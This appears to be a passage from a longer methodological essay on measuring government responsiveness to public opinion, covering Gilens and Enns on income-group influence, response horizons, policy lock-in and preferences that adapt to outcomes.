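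Gilens wanted to know whether policies were more likely to be adopted when support for them within an income group was higher. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) reanalysed his data and found a slope of 0.31 for people at the 10th income percentile and 0.49 for people at the 90th, whom Gilens called affluent. Both support and the chance of adoption are in log-odds, so a rise in support from 50% to 60% (0.41 in log-odds) goes with 13% higher odds of adoption when it occurs among low-income people and 22% higher odds when it occurs among the affluent.

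By these figures, the affluent have more influence than low-income people, but low-income people also have some. Gilens thought that the figures understated the inequality, because the groups usually want similar things. Support among the affluent had a correlation of 0.84 with support among low-income people and 0.94 with support among middle-income people. If policy followed only the affluent, it would still appear to follow everyone else.

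To address this, he kept only the policies on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This left 723 policies for comparing low-income people with the affluent. The slope for the affluent hardly changed, at 0.46, but the slope for low-income people fell to 0.02. Raising affluent support from 20% to 80% increases the predicted chance of adoption from about 20% to about 47%, while the same change in low-income support increases it from about 34% to about 35%.

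Gilens found much the same for middle-income people and concluded that American policy doesn't respond to the median voter. Gilens and Page reached a similar conclusion in 2014 in an analysis that also included interest groups' positions. Newspapers reported the finding widely, often under headlines about rule by the rich. Enns counts more than 8,250 academic works that cite this research.

The term "affluent" can mislead, because an American family at the 90th percentile in 2022 had an income of just over $155,000. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn that much between them. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they had detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but their data cannot be used to test this because they contain no separate estimate of what such people want.

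### Agreement by coincidence

Enns had already challenged the political meaning of these results in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), arguing that two groups can support a policy to different degrees and still have the same priorities. In his hypothetical example, 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent favour more school funding, while 52% and 40% favour a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on both policies, but both groups support school funding more. A politician with time for only one policy would choose school funding whichever group she listened to.

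Real preferences mostly look like this. Middle-income and affluent people were within 10 points of each other on 82% of the questions in Gilens's data, and even on the others, the correlation between the two groups' support was 0.68. Enns calculated how likely each policy would have been to pass if the government had responded to middle-income people as it seemed to respond to the affluent. By his formula, the chance of more school funding in the imagined example would be about 40% instead of 34%. Where the groups differed by more than 10 points, about two thirds of the new predictions fell within the margin of error around the old ones. The margins were wide, so this is weak evidence that the government would have made the same decisions either way, but it suggests that middle-income people had less reason to complain than the headlines implied.

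Strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed in their support by more than 10 points on 72% of the questions. About three quarters of the predictions for those questions changed substantially when Enns gave strong Democrats the response that strong Republicans had received between 1999 and 2004.

This counterfactual keeps preferences fixed and changes whose preferences count. It therefore measures what middle-income people would gain by taking the place of the affluent, not what would happen if they changed their minds.

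Gilens (2015) replies in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that his work had repeatedly distinguished a group's influence over policy from the match between policy and the group's preferences. He accepts that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but he thinks they get it as "coincident beneficiaries" of what affluent people want, without having caused it. If his slopes are right, this description is clearly correct. The middle-income public would be like the little brother who enjoys his afternoons because he likes what the older boys like.

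Counting how often people get their way can be misleading, because the count can fall as their influence grows. Suppose that middle-income and affluent people agree on 90 of 100 proposals and that the affluent win every disagreement. Middle-income people get what they want 90 times. If the two groups instead agree on only 60 proposals and each wins half of the disagreements, middle-income people get what they want 80 times, although they now have some say when the affluent disagree with them.

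### Simpson's paradox

Gilens's reply depends on the slopes. In a 2026 paper, Enns examines whether they can be trusted. He argues that keeping only the policies with a preference gap creates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

Four imaginary policies show how this can happen. Each percentage point of support, whether among the affluent or among low-income people, raises a policy's chance of adoption by 0.15 percentage points. Policies that the affluent like more than low-income people do get an extra 6 points, for unspecified reasons.

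| Policy | Affluent support | Low-income support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 12% + 6% = 18% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 18% + 6% = 24% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 12% |
| D | 50% | 70% | 18% |

Policy B has 20 points more low-income support than policy A, and its chance of adoption is 6 points higher. The same is true of D compared with C. But across all four policies, the average chance of adoption is 18% whether low-income support is 30%, 50% or 70%, so a line fitted to low-income support is flat. A line fitted to affluent support rises from 12% to 18% to 24%. A researcher who saw only these two lines would conclude that affluent people's support matters and low-income people's doesn't, although a point of support from either group adds the same amount to the chance of adoption.

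The line for low-income people is flat because the policies they like less are the ones that get the extra 6 points. Keeping only policies with large gaps makes this worse. If low-income people support a policy by more than 10 points less than the affluent do, their support must be below 90%, and if they support it by more than 10 points more, their support must be above 10%, so the two kinds of policy cover different parts of the scale. In Gilens's data, the affluent were more enthusiastic than low-income people about more than half of the policies.

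Enns tested this explanation by simulation. He generated 1,000 sets of artificial preferences with the same averages and correlations as the real ones. He gave each group's support the same effect on adoption, a slope of 0.164, and also raised the chance of adoption for policies that the affluent liked more, by an amount he took from Gilens's data. When he analysed each set the way Gilens had, the typical slope was −0.01 for low-income people and 0.49 for the affluent. The slope for the affluent was three times its true value, and both slopes were almost exactly what Gilens had reported for the United States.

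Using the real data, Enns also added a variable that equals 1 for policies the affluent like more and 0 for the rest. He calls it a group intercept because it lets the lines for the two kinds of policy have different heights. The slopes became 0.33 for low-income people and 0.31 for the affluent. The near-zero slope for low-income people also disappeared when he instead discarded policies until both kinds had the same spread of support.

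Other researchers had used preference gaps in the same data to compare men with women. Kopkin and Roberts found that women's preferences had essentially no relationship with policy, and Mathisen found a negative one. Enns shows that the relationship is positive both among the policies women like more and among the policies men like more, and turns flat or negative only when one combines the two sets. He also considers the original results unlikely because women are more than half the population and vote at higher rates than men. This argument is weaker than the statistical one, because a large group can still have little influence and rejecting every surprising estimate would defeat the purpose of estimating influence.

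### What is the group intercept?

Without the extra 6 points in the example, the lines for the two groups would have the same slope. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog made a related point with two policies, one that 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich support and another with the figures reversed. If officials give both groups equal weight, each policy is equally likely to pass, and both groups' slopes are zero. So keeping only policies on which the groups' support differs can hide influence, but in a symmetrical case like this it hides both groups' influence equally. Something like the extra 6 points is needed to make one group look powerful and the other powerless.

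In the real data, among policies with the same level of affluent support, those that the affluent like more than low-income people do have about twice the odds of adoption. In the same regression, raising affluent support from about 25% to 75% is associated with the same increase in the odds. The direction is also surprising. If the government responded equally to both groups and nothing else mattered, then among policies with the same affluent support, the ones that low-income people liked less should pass less often, but they pass more often.

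Enns accepts that the difference exists and wants researchers to find out what causes it. He cites the political scientist Robert Erikson, who suggested that proposals favoured by low-income people may face a more difficult political environment, even if politicians don't choose to ignore the people who favour them. Business lobbies, billionaires and politicians' own opinions could all be part of that environment. Enns also doubts that the difference is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, only 17% of affluent people and 6% of low-income people supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The cut therefore counts as a policy that the affluent liked more, but a higher chance of passing it hardly helped the large majority of them who didn't want it.

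In the blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (Gelman, 2026), Gelman asks Enns about the paper. Gelman accepts the methodological point but wonders how much the political conclusion has changed, since a country where policies pass more often when the affluent like them more sounds close to what most people took Gilens to be describing. Enns replies that many people took the claim of no influence literally, and that ordinary voters have a reason to take part in politics if it is false. He also finds it absurd to suppose that politicians track the difference between two groups' support, since they don't have the data to do so.

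The influence of the affluent depends on whether different policies would pass if they wanted something else, not on whether they like the policies that pass. Suppose that affluent support for policy C rises from 30% to 60%, while low-income support stays at 50%. If the extra 6 points in the chance of adoption depend on the affluent liking a policy more than low-income people do, C's chance rises from 12% to 22.5%. If C lacks the extra points for some other reason, such as opposition from business lobbies, its chance rises only to 16.5%. Raising low-income support by 30 points instead would also raise it to 16.5%.

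In the first case the affluent have more than twice as much influence over C as low-income people do, and in the second the two groups have equal influence. Both cases produce the same four rows in the table. Enns's simulation therefore shows that Gilens's numbers can arise when the two groups' slopes are equal. To conclude that they can also arise when the groups' influence is equal, one must assume that a change in what the affluent want would not change the bonus. Erikson's suggestion makes that assumption plausible, but no one has shown that it is true.

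### Why the corrected slopes don't settle it

Enns warns against reading the corrected slopes of 0.33 and 0.31 as proof that American policy responds equally to low-income people and the affluent. He ran more simulations, including some in which policy responded to only one group, and this time removed Simpson's paradox by matching before estimating the slopes.

| True slopes in the simulated country | Estimated slope, low-income | Estimated slope, affluent |
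|---|---|---|
| 0.164 for each group | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0 for low-income, 0.33 for affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 0.33 for low-income, 0 for affluent | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The estimates are nearly the same in all three rows, but the rows represent very different countries. In the second, low-income people could change their minds about every policy and no law would change, provided the affluent didn't change theirs. The groups' preferences are so highly correlated, even where their support differs by more than 10 points, that either group's support can serve as a proxy for the other's. Researchers using Gilens's method can therefore miss a real response to low-income people, and those using the corrected method can find one that doesn't exist. Enns concludes that these data can't show whether policy responds to any particular income group, including low-income people.

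An alternative is to put all the groups into one regression and estimate each group's slope while holding the others' support constant. Gilens tried this with the full data, and so did Gilens and Page. Enns reports that they described the uncorrected results as implausible and relied on a version that corrects for measurement error. Quirks in the wording of poll questions push every group's answers in the same direction, so some of the agreement between groups may come from the questions rather than from what people want.

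The correction lowers the correlation between middle-income and affluent support from 0.94 to 0.78. At 0.94, one group's support accounts for about 88% of the variation in the other's, and at 0.78 for about 61%, so the regression has far more independent variation to use. With the correction, Gilens again found a response only to the affluent. But Enns shows that this result depends on how much shared error one assumes. Nobody can observe that amount, and he thinks the assumed amount was almost certainly too high.

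Other researchers have used the gap itself as a variable. If P is low-income support and R is affluent support, then

aP + bR = (a + b)P + b(R − P).

A regression on P and the gap R − P is therefore equivalent to the regression on P and R and has the same problem. A regression on the gap alone forces the two groups' effects to be equal and opposite. If it showed policy moving with the affluent, it would also show policy moving against low-income people, whether or not that had happened.

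Enns proposes treating the public as a whole, the same advice that followed from the Sobol indices. Gilens also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. These positions are nearly unrelated to public opinion, so correlation is much less of a problem. In a regression that includes the public, business groups and mass-membership groups such as unions, all three have positive effects. Going from the least to the most popular proposal multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22. Going from the strongest opposition to the strongest support multiplies them by about 11 for business groups and about 3 for mass-membership groups. Enns concludes that policy reflects the general public's preferences even after accounting for organised interests.

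This is good evidence against the idea that interest groups decide everything. It doesn't show that the typical citizen has influence, because support among the general public correlates at 0.95 with support among the affluent. If the government listened only to the affluent, the general public would still appear to have a strong effect.

Studies with other data have often found less inequality than Gilens did. Enns cites Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) among several who found similar responsiveness to different income groups. Larry Bartels had reported that US senators responded unequally to rich and poor constituents, but Bhatti and Erikson repeated his analysis with much larger samples and found no evidence of unequal responsiveness. Brunner, Ross and Washington used votes instead of polls. They compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with the votes that residents of rich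 and poor neighbourhoods had cast on the same proposals, and did not find that lower income meant less representation. The great strength of this method is that citizens and legislators answered the same question, and the citizens' answers had consequences. But the legislators might have voted as they did for their own reasons, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have done had their constituents voted differently.

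### What the data can show about a change in preferences

All this research uses preferences as they are, without changing what people want to see how the government responds. A slope estimated across policies shows that popular proposals become law more often than unpopular ones, but not that a proposal would become law if it were more popular. Popular proposals may also be cheaper, simpler or less threatening to anyone powerful. In 1981, 24% of affluent Americans favoured supplying weapons to Communist China. In 1995, 81% favoured government help for able students who couldn't afford college. A line fitted through such cases gives a prediction for supplying weapons with 81% support, but that prediction is based largely on very different proposals, such as student aid.

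Like a Sobol index, the estimated slope also depends on the range of opinion, here the range that researchers happen to observe. Suppose that many towns each have 1,001 voters, who choose between A and B by majority vote. If support for A is spread evenly between 30% and 70% across the towns, a straight line fitted to the results has a slope of 3.75, meaning that A's estimated chance of winning rises by 3.75 percentage points for each extra point of support. If support is spread evenly between 10% and 90%, the slope is about 1.9. A fall in the slope from one decade to the next could therefore mean that people have lost influence, or only that opinion has become more varied.

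Gilens and Enns both fitted curves based on log-odds, which can bend but cannot jump. If some policies pass as soon as they have a majority and others never pass, the fitted curve shows only the average pattern and may not describe any single policy. Enns found in 2015 that the predicted chance of adoption almost never exceeded 50%, even for the most popular proposals, and both he and Gilens interpret this as a bias towards the status quo. The four-year limit could also explain some of the low predicted chances, because it leaves out slower responses, such as those researchers have followed over decades in American states.

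The data also cover only the questions that somebody thought worth asking, so a regression on them cannot detect influence that excludes options, such as trams in the city that offered only roads or buses. Another reader of Gelman's blog suspects that proposals reach the political agenda only when some part of the richest 1% supports them. If so, the richest people could disagree on every question in the data, with no group among them seeming to dominate, and still control which questions people could ask. Enns likewise lists agenda-setting among the places where researchers should look for unequal influence.

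Even a poll about the right policy may not show how much of it people want. Someone who tells a pollster that she favours raising the minimum wage to $12 might prefer $11 or $15 if she could choose. If support for the $12 proposal rises from 50% to 60%, the average minimum wage people want may have risen by a few cents or by several dollars. So the size of the change in preferences is partly unknown, whichever unit a researcher uses.

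For these reasons, the research supports fairly modest claims about counterfactual changes. If support for an ordinary proposal were somewhat higher, with the new supporters spread across the income scale, the government would probably be somewhat more likely to adopt it. Page and Shapiro's results suggest that this also holds for large and lasting changes in opinion, at least on issues that people care about. It is much less certain for a change confined to one income group, since opinion in different income groups so seldom diverges. Polls contain almost no evidence about a public that wants to replace its constitution or abolish an industry, because they hardly ever record such a public.

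Enns recommends methods that come closer to an experiment, such as audit studies, in which researchers send officials requests that differ only in who seems to be making them. If researchers assign the requests to officials at random, differences in the replies can't come from e. Such studies can show that officials treat some people better than others. But a request from one constituent is a much smaller change than a shift in what most of a country wants, and researchers can't assign that shift at random.

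## How long to wait for a response, and outcomes that cannot be undone

Gilens's four-year limit is an example of a response horizon. A researcher who stops too early will call a slow government unresponsive, while one who waits too long may credit a government for a response that came too late to be useful.

### Changes of mind that pass and changes that last

The size of the response to expect depends on how long the change in preferences lasts. After a school roof collapses, people may want more spending on schools for only a year, or from then on. A researcher who imagines a change in preferences has to specify how long it lasts.

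A partial-adjustment model shows why. In this model, each year's policy is partly last year's policy and partly a reaction to what people want now:

P_t = λP_(t−1) + βO_t.

Here P_t is policy in year t (earlier, P was a preference profile), O_t is public opinion in that year, λ is the share of last year's policy that carries over, and β is the immediate effect of opinion on policy. Policy and opinion are measured as differences from their usual levels, so both start at zero. Suppose β is 0.05, λ is 0.9, and opinion rises by one unit.

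If the rise lasts a single year, policy goes up by 0.05 and then fades to 0.045, 0.0405 and so on. In the tenth year it is still 0.019 above its usual level, although nobody has wanted the extra spending for nine years.

If the rise lasts, each year adds another 0.05 to what remains from the years before. Policy is at 0.05 in the first year, 0.095 in the second and 0.136 in the third. It levels off at 0.5, where the 10% that fades each year equals the 0.05 that opinion adds. In general, the long-run response is β/(1 − λ), here ten times the first-year response. After four years policy has reached 0.172, about a third of its long-run level. It passes half of that level in the seventh year and reaches 90% after 22 years.

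Compare this slow government with a quick one that moves by 0.2 in the first year and never goes any further.

| Years after a lasting rise in opinion | Slow government | Quick government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The quick government looks four times as responsive as the slow one over one year, but the slow one looks more than twice as responsive over twenty years. A short horizon can also hide the slow government's response altogether. If spending rises or falls by 0.1 in a typical year for reasons unrelated to opinion, a response of 0.05 will be indistinguishable from those changes.

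Researchers also cannot easily work out the long-run response from the first few years. If λ were 0.85, policy would reach 0.16 after four years, and if λ were 0.95, it would reach 0.19. Few studies could detect that difference, but the long-run responses would be 0.33 and 1.

Under some outcome rules, a temporary change in preferences has either no effect or a long-lasting one, depending on when it happens. Suppose the 1,001 people vote between A and B every five years, and 200 of A's 601 supporters prefer B for just one year. The change has no effect unless a vote falls in that year, in which case B wins and stays in force for five years.

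### How fast American states respond

Caughey and Warshaw (2022), in *Dynamic Democracy*, estimated a model of this kind for the American states. They scored each state's policies in each year from liberal to conservative, separately for economic and cultural issues, and used surveys to score each state's public in the same way. They then predicted policy from 1937 to 2020 using the previous year's opinion and policy in the previous two years. The model gave each state its own baseline and removed changes common to all states in a given year, so the estimates come from years in which a state's public was more conservative or more liberal than usual for that state.

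When a public became more conservative by one standard deviation, policy moved by 0.08 standard deviations in the following year on both economic and cultural issues. If the shift in opinion lasted, the model implies that the effect would grow to 0.31 on economic issues and 0.24 on cultural ones. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2017), an earlier article by the same researchers, covered 1936 to 2014 and also found that small responses accumulated into large policy shifts over many years.

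Vermont's gay rights laws accumulated in this way. The state decriminalised sodomy in 1977, protected gay people from discrimination at work in the early 1990s, introduced civil unions in 2000 and legalised same-sex marriage in 2009. A four-year study starting in 1977 would have recorded only the first step.

Based on the coefficients in the book, a four-year window would capture about 55% of the eventual response on economic issues and about 70% on cultural ones. These shares are uncertain. When Caughey and Warshaw let the coefficients differ between eras, the four-year share for economic policy since 1993 is nearly 90%.

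Those figures describe all of a state's policies taken together, and a single policy is much harder to shift. Suppose a state has the conservative version of some policy and 75% of its public wants the liberal version. Caughey and Warshaw estimate a 3.9% chance that the state switches in the following year, compared with 0.4% when only 25% want the switch. If opinion and the yearly chance stay the same, the state has a 15% chance of switching within four years and a 55% chance within twenty. A researcher with a four-year window would correctly find that a three-to-one majority usually fails to get its way within that time.

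Gilens studied national policy, so these numbers don't apply directly to his work. His window may also have missed slow responses, but that would distort his comparison between income groups only if the policies one group wants take longer to pass than those another group wants.

How well policy appears to match public opinion can depend on when it is measured. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states money to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more people, and a majority in every state supported doing so. By the end of 2014, 26 of the 50 states had expanded the programme, so policy matched majority opinion in about half the states. By the end of 2021, 38 had, and policy matched opinion in about three quarters. At least part of the increase was a response to public opinion, because voters in Idaho, Missouri and several other states passed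 the expansion by ballot initiative. Wisconsin still had not expanded the programme, although support there had risen from 69% to 82% over the decade.

Caughey and Warshaw found that, across 72 policies, state policy matched majority opinion about 40% of the time when an issue was new and about 70% of the time after forty years. But older issues differ from newer ones in other ways. When the researchers followed each policy over time, the match improved by only three percentage points per decade, which would add 12 points in forty years instead of 30. They think this estimate is probably too low, because pollsters tend to stop asking about an issue once governments have settled it. A better match is also only indirect evidence of influence, since people may have come to like the policy they had.

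Comparing states at a single time is like using a very long horizon, because each state has had decades to adjust its policies to public opinion. That comparison gives slopes of 0.52 on economic issues and 0.68 on cultural ones, well above the cumulative effects of 0.31 and 0.24. Some of the difference may come from responses too slow for the yearly model to detect. Some of it probably comes from lasting features of each state, such as its political culture, that affect both opinion and policy.

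Policy can respond to public opinion before voters have a chance to replace their government, so the horizon need not be the next election. Caughey and Warshaw found that changes in which party governs explain at most about a quarter of policy's response to opinion. Policy responded about as much in years when no election had just taken place, which suggests that politicians mostly adapt to opinion while in office.

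A short horizon can exaggerate a response too. Kansas cut its taxes heavily in 2012, and its legislature reversed most of the cuts in 2017. If the cuts had been a response to what Kansans wanted, a study would have found a large effect over four years and very little over ten.

### Long stability and sudden change

Many governments do nothing for a long time and then change policy a great deal, whereas the partial-adjustment model describes a government that moves a little every year. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed this idea in 1993 and called it punctuated equilibrium, a term from the study of evolution. One explanation is institutional friction, the difficulty of getting a decision through committees, courts, vetoes and officials' crowded schedules. Friction blocks small pressures for change, which can then build up until they are strong enough to overcome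 it.

Budgets fit this description. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) examined yearly budget changes in many Western democracies and found that most were small, but enormous ones were far more common than a bell curve would predict. The pattern held in both presidential and parliamentary systems. It was weaker in local governments, and its strength varied between countries with their formal institutions. These findings don't show that the public wanted the large changes, because a war or a lobbying campaign can also push a budget over the barrier.

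Friction makes a study's result depend heavily on when its window falls. Suppose the tax rate people want rises by one point a year, and the government acts only when the gap between the wanted rate and the actual rate reaches 20 points, then closes it completely. The actual rate stays the same for twenty years and then jumps by 20 points. Four out of five four-year windows contain no response. In the fifth, the tax rate rises by 20 points while the rate people want rises by only four, so the government looks five times as responsive as it is. The average over all the windows is correct, at one point of tax per point of opinion, but each window on its own gives either zero or five.

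The size of the change also affects how long the researcher has to wait. This government would respond at once if the rate people wanted suddenly rose by 25 points, but it would never respond if that rate rose by 10 points and stayed there.

How long to wait also depends on which government activity the researcher measures. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compared several stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found that friction increased towards the later stages in each country. A change in what people want may therefore show up in parliamentary questions long before it shows up in the budget. A researcher who waits two years for both could find a response in the questions but none in the budget.

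### When a response comes too late

These examples all support waiting longer, but some outcomes become harder to change while the researcher waits. In the city that only ever builds roads or runs buses, residents who ask for a later Saturday bus get one within a week. Meanwhile, the city sells the last strip of land on which a tram line could run. A study of small preference changes over a short period would rate the residents' influence very highly, but miss that residents who come to want trams next year will have to demolish several hundred homes to get them.

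Lock-in means that an outcome can no longer be reversed, or that reversing it would take a prohibitive amount of money or effort. Hysteresis is a weaker condition, in which the outcome depends on the past as well as the present, so undoing the cause doesn't undo the effect. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 has hysteresis, because at 19 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. The partial-adjustment model has hysteresis if λ is exactly 1, because effects then never fade. A one-year change in opinion would move policy by 0.05 permanently, even if people regretted it the following year.

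Once an outcome can't be undone, any response comes too late to fulfil the original wish. If the people of a valley oppose a dam, and the government agrees with them ten years after the valley has flooded, it can pay compensation or cancel the next dam, but it can't give them what they asked for. A researcher who looked for any change in dam policy within twenty years would still record a success.

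Even when an outcome can still be reversed, a late response is worth less than a prompt one. In the partial-adjustment example, the total shortfall before policy catches up equals nine years of the full eventual response. Caughey and Warshaw similarly observe that opponents of sodomy laws could take little comfort from knowing that a later generation would repeal them.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge noted that in the early days of the car, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

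To illustrate the dilemma, suppose the 1,001 voters adopt policy A by a simple majority, and businesses and households start to plan around it. Each year that A is in force, more people have a reason to resist its removal. Suppose this adds 15 votes a year to what B needs. B then needs 501 votes in year 0, 576 in year 5 and 801 in year 20. From year 34 it needs more votes than there are voters, so A is locked in.

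| Number of people who want B | Last year in which they can replace A |
|---|---|
| 510 | 0 |
| 601 | 6 |
| 700 | 13 |
| 900 | 26 |
| 1,001 | 33 |

The result of an imagined change depends on when it happens. If 700 people come to want B in year 5, they get it, but if they come to want it in year 20, they are 101 votes short, and the shortfall grows the longer they wait.

Delays in voting shorten the time people have to change the outcome. If 700 people want B from year 11 onwards, they have more than the 666 votes B needs that year. But if the group votes only every five years, the next vote is in year 15, when B needs 726. A researcher would find no response whether they waited four years or thirty.

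Now suppose that people discover A's drawbacks gradually, as Collingridge expected. B starts with 400 supporters and gains 10 a year. It has a majority from year 11, but by year 33 it has 730 supporters and needs 996 to win. The margin has grown from 101 people to 266, even though A has been losing support. If B gained 20 supporters a year instead, it would have a majority from year 6, be one vote short in year 20 and win in year 21.

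Real policies can entrench themselves in a similar way. State right-to-work laws ban contracts that require employees to join a union or contribute to one. Caughey and Warshaw argue that over the long term these laws weaken unions and the Democratic Party, the organisations most likely to campaign for repeal. All eleven states of the former Confederacy have such a law, and all but Louisiana adopted theirs before the voting rights reforms of the 1960s. Many Black southerners therefore gained the vote only after a law they had no say in had become harder to repeal. This seems to be hysteresis rather than lock-in, since Michigan, a northern state, repealed its law in 2023.

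### Choosing a horizon

A fixed horizon is the easiest to use. Researchers can apply it to thousands of proposals, and others can check the results. It works well for comparing governments that respond at similar speeds, or for finding out what people can expect within a given period. But as the example of the slow and quick governments shows, it can reverse a comparison between governments that respond at different speeds, and there is no special reason to choose four years over three or ten.

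A researcher with enough data can instead report the whole response over time, which economists call an impulse response. The table of slow and quick governments is a simple example. It shows how much happens at once, how much happens eventually and how long people have to wait, so readers can judge by whichever matters most to them.

The later part of such a curve is usually the weakest, because it relies on estimates of how long policies persist rather than direct observation. It also assumes that the outcome rule stays the same for decades. Caughey and Warshaw estimate that public opinion had essentially no effect on the direction of states' economic policies before 1965, so a curve fitted to the whole period averages over governments that behaved very differently.

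Discounting later responses reduces the curve to a single number. If each year's response counts for 5% less than the previous year's, the slow government scores about 6.6 and the quick one 3.8. If it counts for 20% less, the quick government scores slightly higher, with 0.80 against 0.71. The discount rate therefore has the same effect as a horizon, since a steep rate gives very little weight to anything after the first few years.

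Neither a fixed horizon nor a curve accounts for deadlines. For the dam, the only horizon that matters is the time until the valley floods. A researcher would ask whether a change in what people want would alter the outcome before it became irreversible. This seems the right test for any outcome that people can't undo, including, on Kulveit and colleagues' account, a loss of human influence to AI.

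The difficulty is finding the date. Floods have a schedule, but the point at which a city can no longer build trams may be clear only afterwards, and Collingridge's argument implies that this will be common. The date also depends on how many people change their minds, as the table for the 1,001 voters shows, so each size of change may have its own deadline. Many decisions have no deadline. A library budget, for example, can go up or down every year, and the full curve is more informative for such outcomes.

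When the date is unknown, a researcher can track how hard the outcome is to reverse. In the city, this could be a yearly estimate of what a tram line would cost. For the voters, it is the number of votes B needs, which rose by 15 a year while B gained 10 supporters a year. Anyone who recorded both numbers for the first five years could have seen B falling further behind, almost three decades before A was locked in.

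## When outcomes and AI systems change the preferences being measured

In the last example, the drawbacks of living under policy A led ten more people to support B each year. Outcomes can also have the opposite effect, making people like whatever they have. Preference endogeneity means that preferences depend on the outcomes or systems whose responsiveness a researcher wants to measure. It undermines the measurement because a system that leads people to want what it supplies will match their preferences perfectly, even if those preferences have no effect on it.

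A researcher who imagines a change in preferences still has to decide what happens to the new preferences while the outcome responds. If everyone in the city that offers only roads or buses wanted trams tomorrow, some people would probably stop wanting them after ten more years without any.

### A model in which both sides give way

Let x be how much of something people want, such as spending on schools, and y how much they get, with both measured from a starting point at which they agree. Each year the outcome closes a fraction b of its gap to preferences, and preferences close a fraction c of their gap to the outcome:

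y_(t+1) = y_t + b(x_t − y_t)

x_(t+1) = x_t − c(x_t − y_t)

Now people come to want one unit more, so x is 1 and y is 0. If b is 0.05 and c is 0.2, the outcome rises to 0.05 in the first year and preferences fall to 0.8. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.75, and by a quarter each year after that, because b + c is 0.25. Each year the rise in the outcome accounts for b/(b + c) of the shrinkage, so the outcome and preferences both settle at b/(b + c), which is 0.2.

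People asked for one unit, got 0.2, and by then wanted only 0.2. A survey at that point would show perfect congruence between preferences and the outcome. Comparing it with a survey from before people came to want more would also suggest perfect responsiveness, because preferences and the outcome had both risen by 0.2.

| b (outcome gives way) | c (preferences give way) | Outcome after ten years | Gap after ten years | Final outcome |
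|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same gap in every year, because the gap depends only on the sum of b and c. We therefore can't tell from a record of how closely policy matches opinion whether the government is adapting to the public or the public is adapting to the government. People in the last row have no influence, but after ten years they are much closer to having what they want than people in the first row, whose government will eventually do everything they asked.

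### Demand that falls because the government has met it

Some feedback from outcomes to opinion does not reduce people's influence. Surveys usually ask whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount, rather than how much it should spend. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, treats the answers as a relative preference, R = P* − P, where P* is the level of spending people prefer and P is the actual level. In the two-equation model, R is the gap x − y. If the government raises spending, R falls even if nobody changes their mind about the right level, just as a thermostat turns off the heat once the room is warm.

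Wlezien tested this on American defence spending from 1977 to 1991. He measured R as the percentage of people who said the country was spending too little minus the percentage who said too much. No survey had recorded P*, so he used dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. Each 1% rise in defence appropriations, after inflation, was associated with a 2.7-point fall in R. Fifteen years is a short series, but the fall was still 2.5 points when he left out 1981 and 1982, the years with the largest increases. The response to social spending was only about 0.2 points, and people responded mostly to the total for five programmes, not to each programme's own budget.

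According to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), an interview with Wlezien and his co-author Stuart Soroka, news coverage gives people a good signal of where policy is heading, and the whole public responds to it, not only its best-informed members. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, found that between 1973 and 2019 Americans' preferences for more or less social spending responded to both overall spending and the president's party. A new president might therefore change R before any budget changes.

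Mistaking R for P* can make a responsive government look erratic. Suppose people come to want 10% more spending on schools and the government provides it within three years. R rises and then returns to zero. A researcher who measured preferences only by the survey answers would see a brief change of mood followed by a permanent increase in spending. Comparing one year with another could be even more misleading. Demand for more spending is lowest when spending is high, so the government might appear to do the opposite of what people ask.

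Falling demand also doesn't prove that the preferred level stays the same. If each extra pound of spending raised the amount people prefer by 20 pence, R would still fall by 80 pence. Wlezien's measures of R and P have different units, so nobody can tell from his coefficient whether R falls by the full pound or by less. His result shows that Americans' preferred level of defence spending didn't rise as fast as actual spending, but that preferred level may still have risen somewhat.

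### Preferences that follow the outcome

When preferences do follow the outcome, the feedback is positive, and c in the model measures its strength. One source is opinion leadership, in which politicians take a position and the public adopts it. In a 2017 field experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Daniel Butler, American state legislators wrote to constituents about their positions on various issues, and constituents often adopted those positions even when the letter gave little justification. The effect seems weaker across a whole country. Studies that follow opinion and policy over time have found little sign that governments shift opinion in advance of the policies they plan.

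People may also adapt to what is available without anyone trying to persuade them. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983. He asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if a process that pre-empts the choice has shaped those wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his opinion is a poor reason for denying them to him. A utilitarian would still see no loss in doing so, since the fox doesn't want them.

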